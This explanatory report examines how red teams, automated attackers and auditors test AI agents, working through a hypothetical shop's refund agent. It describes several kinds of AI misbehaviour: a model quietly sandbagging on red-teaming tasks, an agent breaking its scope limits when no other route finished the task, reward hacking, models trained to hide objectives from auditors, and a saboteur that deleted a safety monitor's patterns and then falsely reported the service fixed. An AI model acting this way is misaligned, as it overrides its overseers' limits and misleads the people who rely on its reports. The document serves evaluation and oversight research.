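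iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in the tracker's first results, attackers hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Argon ranked first and Anthropic's models were close behind, but Opus 5's 2.0% in a July test would have beaten Argon. Either the tracker left out Opus 5 or the two tests differ, so a buyer shouldn't combine their figures in one ranking.

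Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its public tests itself and controls the findings. It also sells private evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks, and it wrote 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia ranked last on prompt injection, which is mild evidence that the partnership didn't bias the results in its favour. Buyers can check the published method, but they can't repeat the test because its items are private.

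### People and programs as attackers

CAISI's 81% came from attacks that people wrote, while Shade's success against Beam came from an automated search. Reflection also describes Gray Swan's human competitions, but as a separate test with different scenarios, so the results don't show whether human or automated attackers are better. Human and automated attacks also aren't independent here, because Gray Swan trained Shade partly on techniques people had used in its competitions. Gray Swan had trained Shade's prompt-injection attacker against Claude models too, so Reflection warns against comparing Beam's result with theirs. An attacker may do worse against a model it wasn't trained against, which would make that model look safer.

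OpenAI argues that red teaming in its current form doesn't scale and has become a bottleneck. It used self-play to train a model, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses so that the company can fix them before wider release. Unlike a contest, a program like this can attack every new version of a model overnight.

A model used as the attacker also has to try to make the agent fail. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, including red teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. If the shop used such a model to attack its agent and it found no failures, the agent might be robust, or the attacker might have held back. Human testers can be lazy too, but the shop can motivate them by paying for each confirmed failure. It is unclear what would motivate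 a model in the same way.

### Failures without a hostile message

Some experiments use no attacker and instead give the agent a task that is easier, or only possible, if it breaks a rule. Gray Swan tested Beam in a hacking exercise with a set of computers it was allowed to attack. Beam stayed within those limits in all five runs when it could finish the exercise that way, but went outside them in four out of five runs when that was the only way to finish. In another test, Beam could unblock its work only by overwriting a software registry that other people also used, and it did so in three out of five runs.

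Five runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely, since four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under a third to nearly 100%. But the contrast between the two versions of the hacking exercise is informative, because the agent and the rule were the same and only the difficulty changed. A tester who had used only the easy version would have reported that Beam respects its limits.

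The tracker also measures a related failure, reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to appear to have finished a task. According to iAfrica, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Google has both the model that is hardest to hijack and one of the models most likely to cheat unprompted. Because these are different models, this doesn't prove that resisting hijacking conflicts with avoiding cheating, but a company that looks only at prompt injection scores could easily choose badly. The shop's own agent did something similar when it issued store credit after the payment service rejected a second refund.

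### Whether the agent takes the test for real

Simulated workplaces often look artificial. For example, a mailbox might contain only six emails, including one with a login code and another asking the agent to forward that code. A capable model may infer from such details that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, whether the model's output mentions a possible test or only its behavior changes.

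A model that recognises a trap can distort the result in either direction. It may behave more carefully than it would in real use, which makes the attack's measured success rate too low. This is the Volkswagen problem that Brundage raised about audits. The model might also decide that nothing in the simulation is real and take a harmful action it would otherwise refuse, which makes the rate too high. Watching the agent's actions doesn't distinguish these cases, because the record of tool calls looks the same whatever the model believed.

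Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, considers evaluation awareness in agents serious enough to need its own research programme. Its *All Governances Papers* summarises its advice to NIST, which includes developing technical methods to deal with the problem.

One partial remedy is to build tests from real work. For the coding scenarios in their competition, Dziemian and colleagues copied public software projects and began each test with a conversation derived from real records of coding agents. Attacks succeeded least often in these scenarios, in 2.5% of attempts, compared with 4.8% against agents that used tools such as email and shopping services. The researchers suggest that the coding records may resemble the material developers use to train their models to be safe. The coding tasks might also have been harder to attack, since the two groups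 of scenarios differed in much more than realism.

To test Beam, Gray Swan used 85 records of real coding agents and personal assistants at work. In each record, it inserted an attack where an outsider could plausibly have put text, then let Beam continue from there. This avoids the six-email mailbox, but Beam inherits decisions that another model made, and Reflection warns that it may behave unexpectedly as a result.

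The shop could use the same method more easily, because its records come from its own agent. Its engineers could take last month's refund conversations, remove the customers' details, add a hostile sentence to an order note and see what the agent does next. If they also run the unaltered conversations, they will see whether the agent behaves differently in the test than it did with real customers.

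Testing the finished product is even more realistic. Gray Swan has organised a three-week competition, sponsored by Reflection and other developers, with prizes for hijacking agents inside the software that customers use. To succeed, an attack must get past both the model and any defences around it.

### From a success rate to a loss

Most of the other experiments also use simulated tools. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a language model or a prepared script stands in for the email service or the bank, so an attack succeeds once the agent makes the forbidden request. The shop's payment service would block many such requests, because it now blocks any amount over $200 and any card except the original one. An attack that wins a prize in a competition might therefore cost the shop no money.

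Contestants also knew more than a thief would, because they could read the conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks happen. But the rates are averages, and a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes, so a skilled thief could succeed more often than 0.5% or 8.5% of the time. A thief who can exchange several emails with the agent also has options that the contest didn't allow.

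Competitions also don't show how many people would attack the shop, because the organisers paid the attackers to take part. Suppose the shop is choosing between a model that 2% of attackers can defeat within 15 attempts and one that 20% can, and that each successful attack costs $200. With 10 such attackers a year, the expected losses are $40 and $400, so the safer model is worth at most $360 a year more to the shop. With 1,000 attackers, the difference is $36,000. The shop can get a better idea of how many attackers to expect by counting the suspicious emails it already receives.

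## Experiments that test the checkers

Attacking an agent tests the agent, but it doesn't test the attacker's skill or the reliability of an auditor's approval. Scoring a checker requires knowing the right answer independently, either by measuring the same thing again or by planting a fault and seeing whether the checker finds it. Researchers have done both. The most thorough experiment took place in Indian factories and didn't involve AI.

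### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays an auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water. Strict rules require auditors to renew their certificates every two years and bar them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors can also lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile mill, so some auditors had probably never taken the measurements.

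*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's regulator. The researchers randomly selected half of 473 factories, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditors a flat rate of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

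Near the end, the engineers also re-measured pollution at factories under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

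Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this fall, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so these factories had the most to gain from cleaning up.

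The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new scheme became eligible at the same time, so there was no randomised comparison. The changes also depend on one another. A flat fee from a central fund does little good if the factory can still pick a lenient auditor. A company that pays its red team from a neutral fund but controls everything else therefore has no reason to expect an 80% improvement.

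Two local conditions also helped. The engineers could measure the ground truth with ordinary equipment, and the regulator had a record of acting on violations, having cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the study. The shop's bank ledger similarly makes the ground truth easy to check, but a truthful report about its agent will change little unless somebody can penalize the shop for ignoring it.

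Re-measurement works for pollution because factories commit many real violations. Dangerous faults in AI models may be too rare for a checker to encounter one during the test, so researchers plant the faults themselves.

### A model with a hidden objective

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal that it was doing so. They then gave it to four teams of researchers who didn't know what was wrong with it. Three of the teams discovered the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

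Such an exercise shows that people can find a concealed fault, but four teams are too few to establish how often they would. The same people can't try again, because they now know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the problem to an AI auditor, which can start afresh each time. It found the objective in 13% of single investigations and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and pooled the findings, the rate rose to 42%. They had used this problem while developing the auditor, so the auditor might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

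Tools for examining the computations inside the model and a way to search its training data were key to these successes. A company that rents a model over the internet usually has neither, so the shop couldn't repeat this audit and would have to rely on the developer's.

Bricken and colleagues also tested an automated red teamer, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it also produced many transcripts that might or might not show a problem, and a person had to read them.

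### Fifty-six faulty models

*AuditBench* tests auditors on a much larger set of faults. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version agrees with users even when they are wrong, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third, given an impossible programming problem, writes code that only produces the answers the tests expect and presents it as a complete solution. The team then trained the models not to admit their hidden behaviours when asked.

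The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It talked to a model, with or without extra tools, then submitted ten guesses about what was wrong, and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone and 58% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the faulty model then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that examine the model's internal computations helped less, unlike in the earlier exercise.

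Some tools made the auditor perform worse. One technique was meant to make the model more honest, but the model often reported faults it didn't have. The auditor followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases the auditor had a useful tool but didn't use it. In two-thirds of the runs where it had to operate plain-text continuation itself, it never did so.

Giving the auditor summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming program, had mixed effects. With the summaries, the auditor recognised the models that defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it recognised the models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60. In runs where it read the summaries, the auditor questioned the model roughly one-third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri. A human team that starts by reading last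 year's report might narrow its search in the same way, so it may be worth having some testers read the report only after their own first attempts.

The auditor's score also depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. On average across the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had received the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which method best represents the faults of future models. An auditor that does well on one kind of planted fault could therefore do badly on real ones.

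### False alarms

In *AuditBench*, an auditor with ten guesses can make nine false accusations and still succeed. In practice, false accusations are harmful because a developer might delay a sound model or learn to ignore its auditors. To measure them, an exercise has to include models with nothing wrong.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise of this kind, led by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging is when a model conceals what it can do, for instance by deliberately failing a test of dangerous abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a second team had 160 person-hours to identify them. The second team classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it found the sandbagger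 it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

A checker who called all five models harmless without testing them would have scored three out of five but missed both sandbaggers. A single score is therefore a poor summary of a checker's performance, and an exercise should report misses and false alarms separately.

Taylor and colleagues caution that results from one team and so few models can't provide a reliable detection rate. Their first team had also trained the models specifically to defeat the second, as a malicious developer might, and faults that arise by accident may be easier to find. Training the sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test question restored their full performance. This sometimes improved harmless models too, so it couldn't reliably identify the sandbagging ones, but a developer could use it on every model before testing.

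Auditors did much better when the faulty models weren't trying to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur deleted the patterns the monitor was supposed to detect and reported that the service was fixed.

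Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, which would happen by chance once in 32 tries. Petri's overall report and average scores, however, revealed only one of the three models that sabotaged. Its summaries of individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but these were lost among thousands of others, many of them about conversations with unrelated misbehaviour. The researcher found the other two models by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

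Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated report would have been enough if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones. But the saboteurs were easier to catch than a real one might be, because they sometimes acted openly and nobody had trained them to hide or to behave well when they recognised a test. The result supports having a person read the worst transcripts, but is weak evidence that the same audit would catch a careful saboteur.

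### When two models make the same mistake

All these automated auditors are AI models, so they may share blind spots with the models they examine. Shared blind spots were an assumption in the economic theory of verification, and researchers have since measured part of the overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On four-option questions, two models that err independently and choose at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. A higher rate suggests that the models have something in common. The study found that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so between models that are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture.

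Part of this agreement may arise because some wrong answers are nearly right, and two good models could each choose them without sharing any particular defect. The measure also covers only the cases in which both models err, so it doesn't show how often a checker misses an agent's mistakes, which is the number the shop needs. A related study, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), uses a measure that also accounts for right answers and the probabilities that models assign to each option. It concludes that similarity between models undermines their use as checkers.

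The finding that better models share a larger fraction of their errors is a problem for companies that have one model judge another. Suppose a shop's agent gets 500 refunds wrong in a year and the judge passes 40% of them, leaving 200 undetected. After the shop upgrades both models, the agent makes only 200 errors a year, but the judge passes 70% of them, leaving 140 undetected. The shop is better off, but a manager who assumed that the new judge also caught 60% of errors would expect only 80 to go undetected.

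A judge from a different developer should help, but accurate models from different developers may still make the same mistakes. An AI red team may likewise overlook an attack for the same reason that the agent is vulnerable to it. The shop can test the judge directly by mixing wrong refunds it found through the ledger with correct ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the judge passes. Programs that score benchmarks need checking too, since a flaw in the scoring can let an agent pass without doing the task.

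### Why people miss rare errors

Many organisations rely on a person to review what an agent has done, like the manager with sixty refunds to approve. Nearly all of the refunds will be correct, which makes it harder to notice the few that aren't.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching displays for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Professionals are also susceptible, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Drivers are also less likely to notice hazards when hazards are rare, according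 to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

One explanation is that people become more likely to answer "no target" after a long run of displays without one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another in the title of their study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Feedback might correct a habit of answering "no target", but shorter sessions might do more to reduce mind wandering.

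Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly, but only one helped. It added short periods in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right, and it also increased false alarms. A company that adds a second reviewer, or tells the first to take more time, may therefore gain less than it expects. These experiments tested visual search, so the size of the effect may differ for reviewing refunds.

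Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports show screeners artificial ones. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or other prohibited item into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Whether or not the screener flags the item, they then see a message revealing the test and their result. The airport can record how many of these images each screener finds, and screeners see threats more often and get regular feedback.

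The measurement is imperfect because some inserted images are much harder to spot than others, and some look unrealistic. In 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration published Monichetti and Snyder's *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, a plan to test whether the artificial images were as realistic as images of real threats. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) investigated when an airport could fairly use the results to judge an individual screener, and recommended aggregating the data.

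The shop could copy the method. If 2% of its refunds are wrong, a manager who reads sixty a day will see about one error. The engineers could add five false refunds a day, which the payment service would refuse to pay whatever the manager decided, and tell the manager afterwards which ones were false. About one refund in ten would then be wrong. In the laboratory, when targets are that common, people still miss many of them, sometimes 40% or more, so the false refunds may not make the manager much more alert. But the shop would at least learn how many errors the manager misses.

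### What 14 out of 20 is worth

Suppose the shop's engineers plant 20 faults in the copy of their system, and an outside team finds 14. The team's measured detection rate is 70%, but with only 20 faults, luck plays a large part. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 46% to 88%. If the true rate were below that range, the chance of finding 14 or more faults would be less than 2.5%, as would the chance of finding 14 or fewer if the true rate were above it.

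The same calculation shows how little the smaller exercises can establish about detection rates:

| Exercise | Found | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams in the exercise by Marks and colleagues | 3 of 4 succeeded | 75% | 19% to 99% |
| Automated red teamer tested by Bricken and colleagues | 7 of 10 behaviours | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| Auditor with Petri, tested by Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 saboteurs | 100% | 29% to 100% |
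| The shop's outside team | 14 of 20 faults | 70% | 46% to 88% |

If a second team found 10 of the shop's 20 faults, its interval would be 27% to 73%, so the shop couldn't conclude that the second team was worse than the first. If the shop planted 100 faults and the first team found 70, that team's interval would narrow to about 60% to 79%.

The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many real faults remain. Suppose the first team found 7 real faults along with the 14 planted ones. If it finds 70% of all faults, there were 10 real ones and 3 remain. At the ends of the interval, about 1 or about 8 would remain. The shop might release the agent if about 1 remained and delay it if about 8 did.

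The shop needs to check the planted faults before it relies on any of these figures. If a fault doesn't work, the team will seem to have missed something that wasn't there. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) first screened models from *AuditBench* and kept seven that clearly showed their planted behaviour. The shop's engineers can trigger each fault themselves and confirm that it causes a loss in the test accounts. They should also include some parts with no planted fault, since a team that reports every part as faulty would find all 20 faults.

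### Faults nobody thought to plant

The 70% applies only to faults like the planted ones, and people can plant only faults they have thought of. If the shop's engineers think only of fraud, they will plant 20 faults that let someone deceive the agent and none that involve a slow payment service, so a team that finds all 20 could still miss the triple refund.

This can badly distort the estimate of how many faults remain. Suppose the agent has 10 real faults that resemble the planted ones and 10 of a kind nobody has considered. The team finds 70% of the first group and 10% of the second, for a total of 8. Dividing 8 by 0.7, the detection rate for planted faults, gives an estimate of about 11 faults, with 3 still to be found, when 12 actually remain.

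Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones that develop more gradually, because training a model in one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of it.

Kane and colleagues tried to get around this by testing for natural faults as well. Their method briefly trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, while allowing only a small part of the model to change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up faster. They first tested the method on models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their responses. It distinguished these from normal models, which ten standard attacks had failed to do. They then turned to Qwen3.6, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code it hasn't run. This fault had not been planted, but discovered in an earlier large-scale search for hostile prompts.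 With only 5% of the trainable part free to change, the model learned to make such claims readily, but it did not learn to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

This is encouraging for auditors who suspect a particular fault but can't find the prompt that triggers it. They still have to suspect the fault first, because they need examples to train on. The researchers also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

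The shop can make its planted faults less predictable by taking some from past incidents and asking people outside the engineering team to invent others. Random re-checks against the bank ledger can also find faults that nobody predicted. If they turn up wrong refunds caused by an overlooked currency conversion, the engineers can fix the conversion and plant variants of the fault the following month.

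## Interviews and case records from inside organisations

The experimenters wanted to know whether the checkers would succeed. A red team inside a company, however, works for people who have a product to launch, and a serious finding can delay it. Interviews with testers and official records of exercises that went wrong give some idea of how organisations respond to such findings.

### Seventeen interviews in China

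The most detailed account is the study by Ren and colleagues, who interviewed 17 people in China. They found their first participants on LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord and asked them to suggest others, a method called snowball sampling. The participants included testers inside technology companies, staff of outside testing firms, university researchers and an expert on crisis management.

All the participants had dealt with harmful AI-generated content. The researchers excluded two people who tested AI systems in textile factories, because they were checking for substandard cloth rather than harm to users. The participants' average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The researchers used the first two interviews to refine their questions. The other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average, and some of the study's counts cover only those 15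 people.

Three patterns recurred. Some organisations resisted findings that would be expensive to act on. Others aimed for the minimum that regulators would accept. In others, the testers' habits and their closeness to the developers narrowed the range of attacks they tried.

### Letting the other side win

Red teaming often began only after developers had built the software (11 participants), and sometimes just before its public release (4). A serious finding at that stage means redoing finished work and perhaps missing the launch date. One tester at an outside firm recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid "a lot of potential trouble later on".

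Another tester and his colleagues attacked weather-forecasting software. They got it to report invented weather disasters with entertaining details, and the managers liked these reports enough to consider using them to promote the product on social media. But the testers also found a way to pause the sensors that supplied the AI system with data. This flaw was in the system's basic design, and the defenders could not repair it. The managers became furious and ordered the testers to stop.

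In this account, the managers' reaction depended on how much work the finding would create for them. If that is common, the surviving reports will mostly contain flaws that were easy to fix. Suppose testers find ten flaws in the shop's agent. Engineers can repair eight of them in an afternoon each, but the other two would require a new payment system. If the manager ends the exercise before the testers write up those two, the report lists only the eight repaired flaws. An auditor who checks whether the shop repairs every confirmed failure within 30 days would find a perfect record.

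The red teams also had little influence inside their organisations. On one government project, the red team had six junior testers and the blue team had 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns, and a student on a short contract is in a weak position to insist that a product isn't ready.

Outside requirements can change this. A woman who tested a virtual try-on app for make-up and clothes said its early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, which put the company under pressure. People there joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. The director may have disliked the results as much as the managers of the weather software did, but the company couldn't waive Apple's requirements.

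Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes are still easy to make and testers seem less disruptive. For the shop's agent, someone could have asked at the first design meeting where the $200 limit would be enforced, and an engineer could have put it in the payment service from the start. But early testing can't replace later testing, because some failures, like the triple refund, happen only when the finished agent works with a real payment service.

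### Five thousand forbidden words

The crisis-management expert helped test a chatbot the government developed. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, a team of four tested a system that writes comments under users' posts. Each member handled a share of the keywords, and the team discussed only those keywords.

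A keyword list is a particularly crude fixed test set, because a model can express a forbidden idea in permitted words or use a forbidden word to warn someone. The shop testing its agent this way might ban the phrase "gift card" because fraudsters often ask for them. The test would then fail an agent for warning a customer about gift-card fraud, but it would not catch an agent that sent $180 to a thief without using the phrase.

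An engineer at an online retailer explained why a company might be content with such a test. She said violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single out her firm, so it put shareholders first and would aim to be "the second least" compliant company on AI safety.

She was one employee describing her firm's attitude, and nobody checked her account against what the firm did. But the incentive she described is plausible, and Gujarat's polluters faced a similar one. A regulator who punishes only the worst offender gives every other company a reason to do only slightly better than that offender. If they all do so, standards can fall across the industry while the companies' ranking stays the same.

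Some interviewees worked differently. An engineer on an AI therapy product said that when someone helping to test it showed signs of distress, his team contacted them and arranged for a human counsellor to follow up. Two university researchers said they reported their findings directly to regulators, which the company testers largely avoided doing.

### Habits of attack

Testers who work closely with developers learn what defences the system has. One participant said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in that training, so they attack where the developers have already built defences and become less creative. The shop's engineers, who know how carefully they worded the agent's instructions, could easily make the same mistake by attacking the wording and never thinking about the payment service.

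The expert on the government chatbot had the opposite problem. His manager told the testers to use their imagination and skip any method already described online, because the engineers would have fixed it. But nobody can know that a fix works without testing it. Microsoft's red team found that simple attacks often succeeded, and in Gray Swan's competition some attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. A team that must always invent something new may miss an old attack that anyone could copy from a website.

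Few participants had studied the people they were supposed to protect. When Ren and colleagues asked who those people were, one tester mentioned people who easily believe what others tell them, another teenagers, and a third only her company's customers. These answers are too vague to serve as threat models. One outside firm recruited aggressive users to attack systems alongside its professional testers, which at least brought in people who didn't think like the developers.

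Experts couldn't always stand in for users either. The therapy company consulted psychologists, and their questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or annoyed to receive them from an AI system. People also became impatient, so the company shortened the questionnaires. Similarly, an experienced refunds clerk can tell the shop's testers which stories dishonest customers invent, but may not foresee how an honest customer reacts when a machine asks for proof.

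### Distrust of automated tools

Of the 15 participants in the main interviews, 11 had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but didn't rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate, poorly performing or unsuited to their needs. One said that judging harmful content often takes human thinking because a machine lacks the emotional capacity to understand it.

A few testers used AI for narrower jobs. One needed a large volume of convincing misinformation to feed into a model and couldn't find enough online, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each piece in many versions, which partly made up for a shortage of people. His colleagues adopted the method, and he said the red team then began to lead the exercises instead of the blue team.

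The distrust probably applies less to agents. The participants mostly needed tools to judge whether a text or picture was harmful, and people often disagree about that. A program that attacks the shop's agent can instead check the ledger to see whether money moved. Automated attackers have also improved since these interviews, as the results for Shade and GPT-Red suggest.

### How far the interviews can be trusted

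Ren and colleagues don't estimate how common any of the three patterns is, and their sample couldn't support an estimate. Participants recommended one another, so they may share the same complaints. Most were young and new to the work, so they heard the hint to let the blue team win but not the discussion behind it. Their managers might have said that the testers had gone beyond the agreed scope, or that a repair was already planned. The study also doesn't compare what restricted and unrestricted teams found, so it can't show how many failures the pressure concealed.

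The setting also matters, because lists of politically sensitive terms reflect Chinese rules on speech, and a company elsewhere would have to meet different requirements. Most participants tested text or images for harmful content, not agents that spend money or delete files. However, the pressure of a launch date doesn't depend on what the product does. The weather software was the closest case to an agent, since the testers interfered with working equipment instead of provoking offensive text, and this case met the strongest resistance in the study.

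### Findings without follow-up

Public records of early exercises at American and British developers point to some of the same problems. In 2024 Feffer and Sinha examined six of these exercises, on models including GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and the first two versions of Claude. All six revealed problems with the models, including harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but no developer withheld its model as a result.

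The exercises were not necessarily formalities, because the developers proposed or adopted measures to reduce the harm, and some flaws don't justify cancelling a release. But the developers often gave no details of these measures, so outsiders struggled to tell whether they worked. Only three of the six developers published examples of the harmful behaviour, and none published its full cost.

Vague goals also affected what the testers found. Several exercises had testers look for "harmful" behaviour in general, in the hope that different people would try different things. In one, testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Members of the public typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two developers described six or seven months of testing before release. A short exercise with a broad goal can therefore produce many findings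 that all concern one weakness.

Feffer and Sinha also pointed out that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, because doing so conflicts with their interests. Outsiders are freer to recommend it but usually can't enforce it. The shop could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that certain results, such as any payment to a stranger's card, will stop the launch until someone has fixed the fault and the testers have attacked the fix.

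Such an agreement is easier to write for an agent. The two and their colleagues surveyed 104 research papers. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms that people may define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nobody would accept, such as leaking private data. An unauthorised payment clearly belongs in the second group. The manager can't argue that a $180 theft is a matter of taste. The managers of the weather software couldn't make that argument either, but they still stopped the tests.

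In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out that employees may not be free to refuse a red-teaming assignment, and that confidentiality agreements can prevent them from raising concerns in public. Companies have rewarded some outside experts with prestige, job opportunities or credit for using the model, which gives those experts a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues add that it is unclear how many of the problems that red teams found have been fixed.

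All four authors work at Microsoft Research, but they state that their essay uses no internal information and isn't based on a particular study. It is useful mainly for questions that nobody has yet answered with data. The essay also gives an example of a check that proves less than it seems to. The organisers of a public red-teaming event concluded that it had been safe for participants because none of them used the therapists on call. But people may avoid a therapist out of embarrassment, or because they don't realise they need one.

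The strain can also affect the quality of testing. A participant in the study by Ren and colleagues said that men who found it distressing to review AI-generated pornography had moved to other work or resigned, and that managers gradually gave all of this reviewing to women, whom they considered less likely to leave. When testers leave, the company loses what they have learned about its system. Testing a refund agent is less disturbing, but testers could also leave if the shop ignores everything they report.

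Majumdar and colleagues criticise red teaming as too narrow. They say companies mostly look for flaws in a model they have already built and neglect how it behaves inside a larger system. They also say that most AI experts fail to consider threats from insiders and that most testing is in English. A team with these habits would miss the shop's warehouse worker, both because he is an insider and because his attack depends on the agent reading order notes. Their paper is an argument with references, and it doesn't count how many companies have these faults.

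### What the makers of agents disclose

Buyers have to rely on what these companies publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gathered public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card covering the agent itself and not just its model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

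Compliance documents were much easier to find. Only five of the 30 agents had no compliance standard on record. HubSpot, for example, whose Breeze product lets companies build agents for office work, lists SOC 2 among its certifications and says that an outside firm, PacketLabs, did a penetration test. But it doesn't publish the method or the results, so buyers don't learn what the testers attacked, which tools the agent had, or whether the testers got in.

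Disclosure was only slightly better for the most autonomous agents. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for just four of the 13 agents that operated at frontier levels of autonomy. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a researcher says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying language model.

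A company that publishes no test results may still have done testing and kept the results private, either to avoid helping attackers or for fear of bad publicity. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and 23% responded in some form, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. However, 18 of the agents had a bug bounty or another programme for outsiders to report weaknesses. The index records what a customer could find out, which matters because the customer has to decide without the private results.

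### Surveys of companies that use agents

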